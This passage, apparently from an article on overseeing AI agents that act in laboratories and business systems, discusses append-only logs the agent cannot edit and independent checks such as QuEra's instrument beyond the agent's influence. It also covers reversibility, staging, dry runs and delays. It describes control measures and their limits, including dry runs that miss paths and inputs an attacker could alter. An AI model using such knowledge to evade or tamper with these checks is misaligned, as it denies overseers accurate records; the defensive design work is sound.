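The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the record. The Duke gate writes every call and approval decision to an append-only log, where software can add entries but not change old ones.

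A transcript of the agent's conversation can't replace measurements from the equipment. It may contain a command to heat a sample to 40 degrees and a reply of "OK", but this only shows that some software accepted the command. The heater could have failed, or someone could have moved the sample.

QuEra's laser can settle at a wrong frequency after a disturbance and still look locked. The recovery script therefore reports success only if one signal confirms the lock and a separate measurement confirms the wavelength. QuEra also checked the agent's tuning on an instrument the agent could not influence.

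A record can also leave out people's work. According to Anthropic's announcement, after a camera at Tetsuwan Scientific detected bubbles in a tube, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that, in Tetsuwan's own account, a person also carried the plate to the centrifuge and back. A log of the agent's commands could easily omit this step, along with any mistake the person made, such as picking up the wrong plate.

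### What can people undo?

Database edits are usually the easiest to reverse, provided the old value still exists. Many databases can also group changes and discard them all before they become final. But restoring a record doesn't undo what happened because of the edit. If an agent changes a supplier's bank account number and the company then pays an invoice, correcting the number won't recover the money.

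A researcher can easily cancel a computing job before it starts and loses little except the job's place in the queue. Once the job is running, cancelling it saves only the remaining computing time.

A laboratory cannot recover a sample once it is used up. It can keep part of the sample in reserve for another attempt, but some samples are too small to divide. Approval before the run is therefore much more useful here than a perfect record afterwards. By contrast, QuEra could let its agent try thousands of settings unattended partly because the software could undo a bad one.

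### Staging, dry runs and delays

Staging means preparing a change somewhere it has no effect until a person or another program releases it. The lunch agent could save a draft order, and a database agent could edit a copy of the customer records. The reviewer can then compare the proposed version with the current one instead of interpreting the commands. Anthropic similarly advises companies to try unvetted outside tools on fake data first. That reveals some problems, but a remote tool may behave differently with real data.

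A dry run works out what a set of commands would do without carrying them out. The Duke gate's simulator does this, but it follows only one path through each script. Wang and colleagues explain that checking every path is not a general solution, because the number of paths grows too quickly. If a script makes ten measurements and chooses between two actions after each, it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible paths. With twenty, it has more than a million. If a measurement also decides how many times a loop repeats, nobody can list all the paths beforehand.

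False data can pass through a dry run unchanged. If an agent ordering lunch has the wrong headcount, its draft order will too. The draft helps only if the reviewer checks it against a source the attacker could not alter.

Delaying an approved action leaves time to cancel it. A company could hold the agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes, or a computing centre could hold large jobs for an hour. The delay helps only if someone reviews the action during that time, and it suits emails better than work with an unstable sample or a reaction already running.

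Laboratories can also rehearse with cheap materials, as Carnegie Mellon did when it used a dye in place of a drug. A rehearsal with water might show that a robot arm can reach a plate, but it probably wouldn't have revealed the bubbles that formed in Genentech's viscous protein solution.
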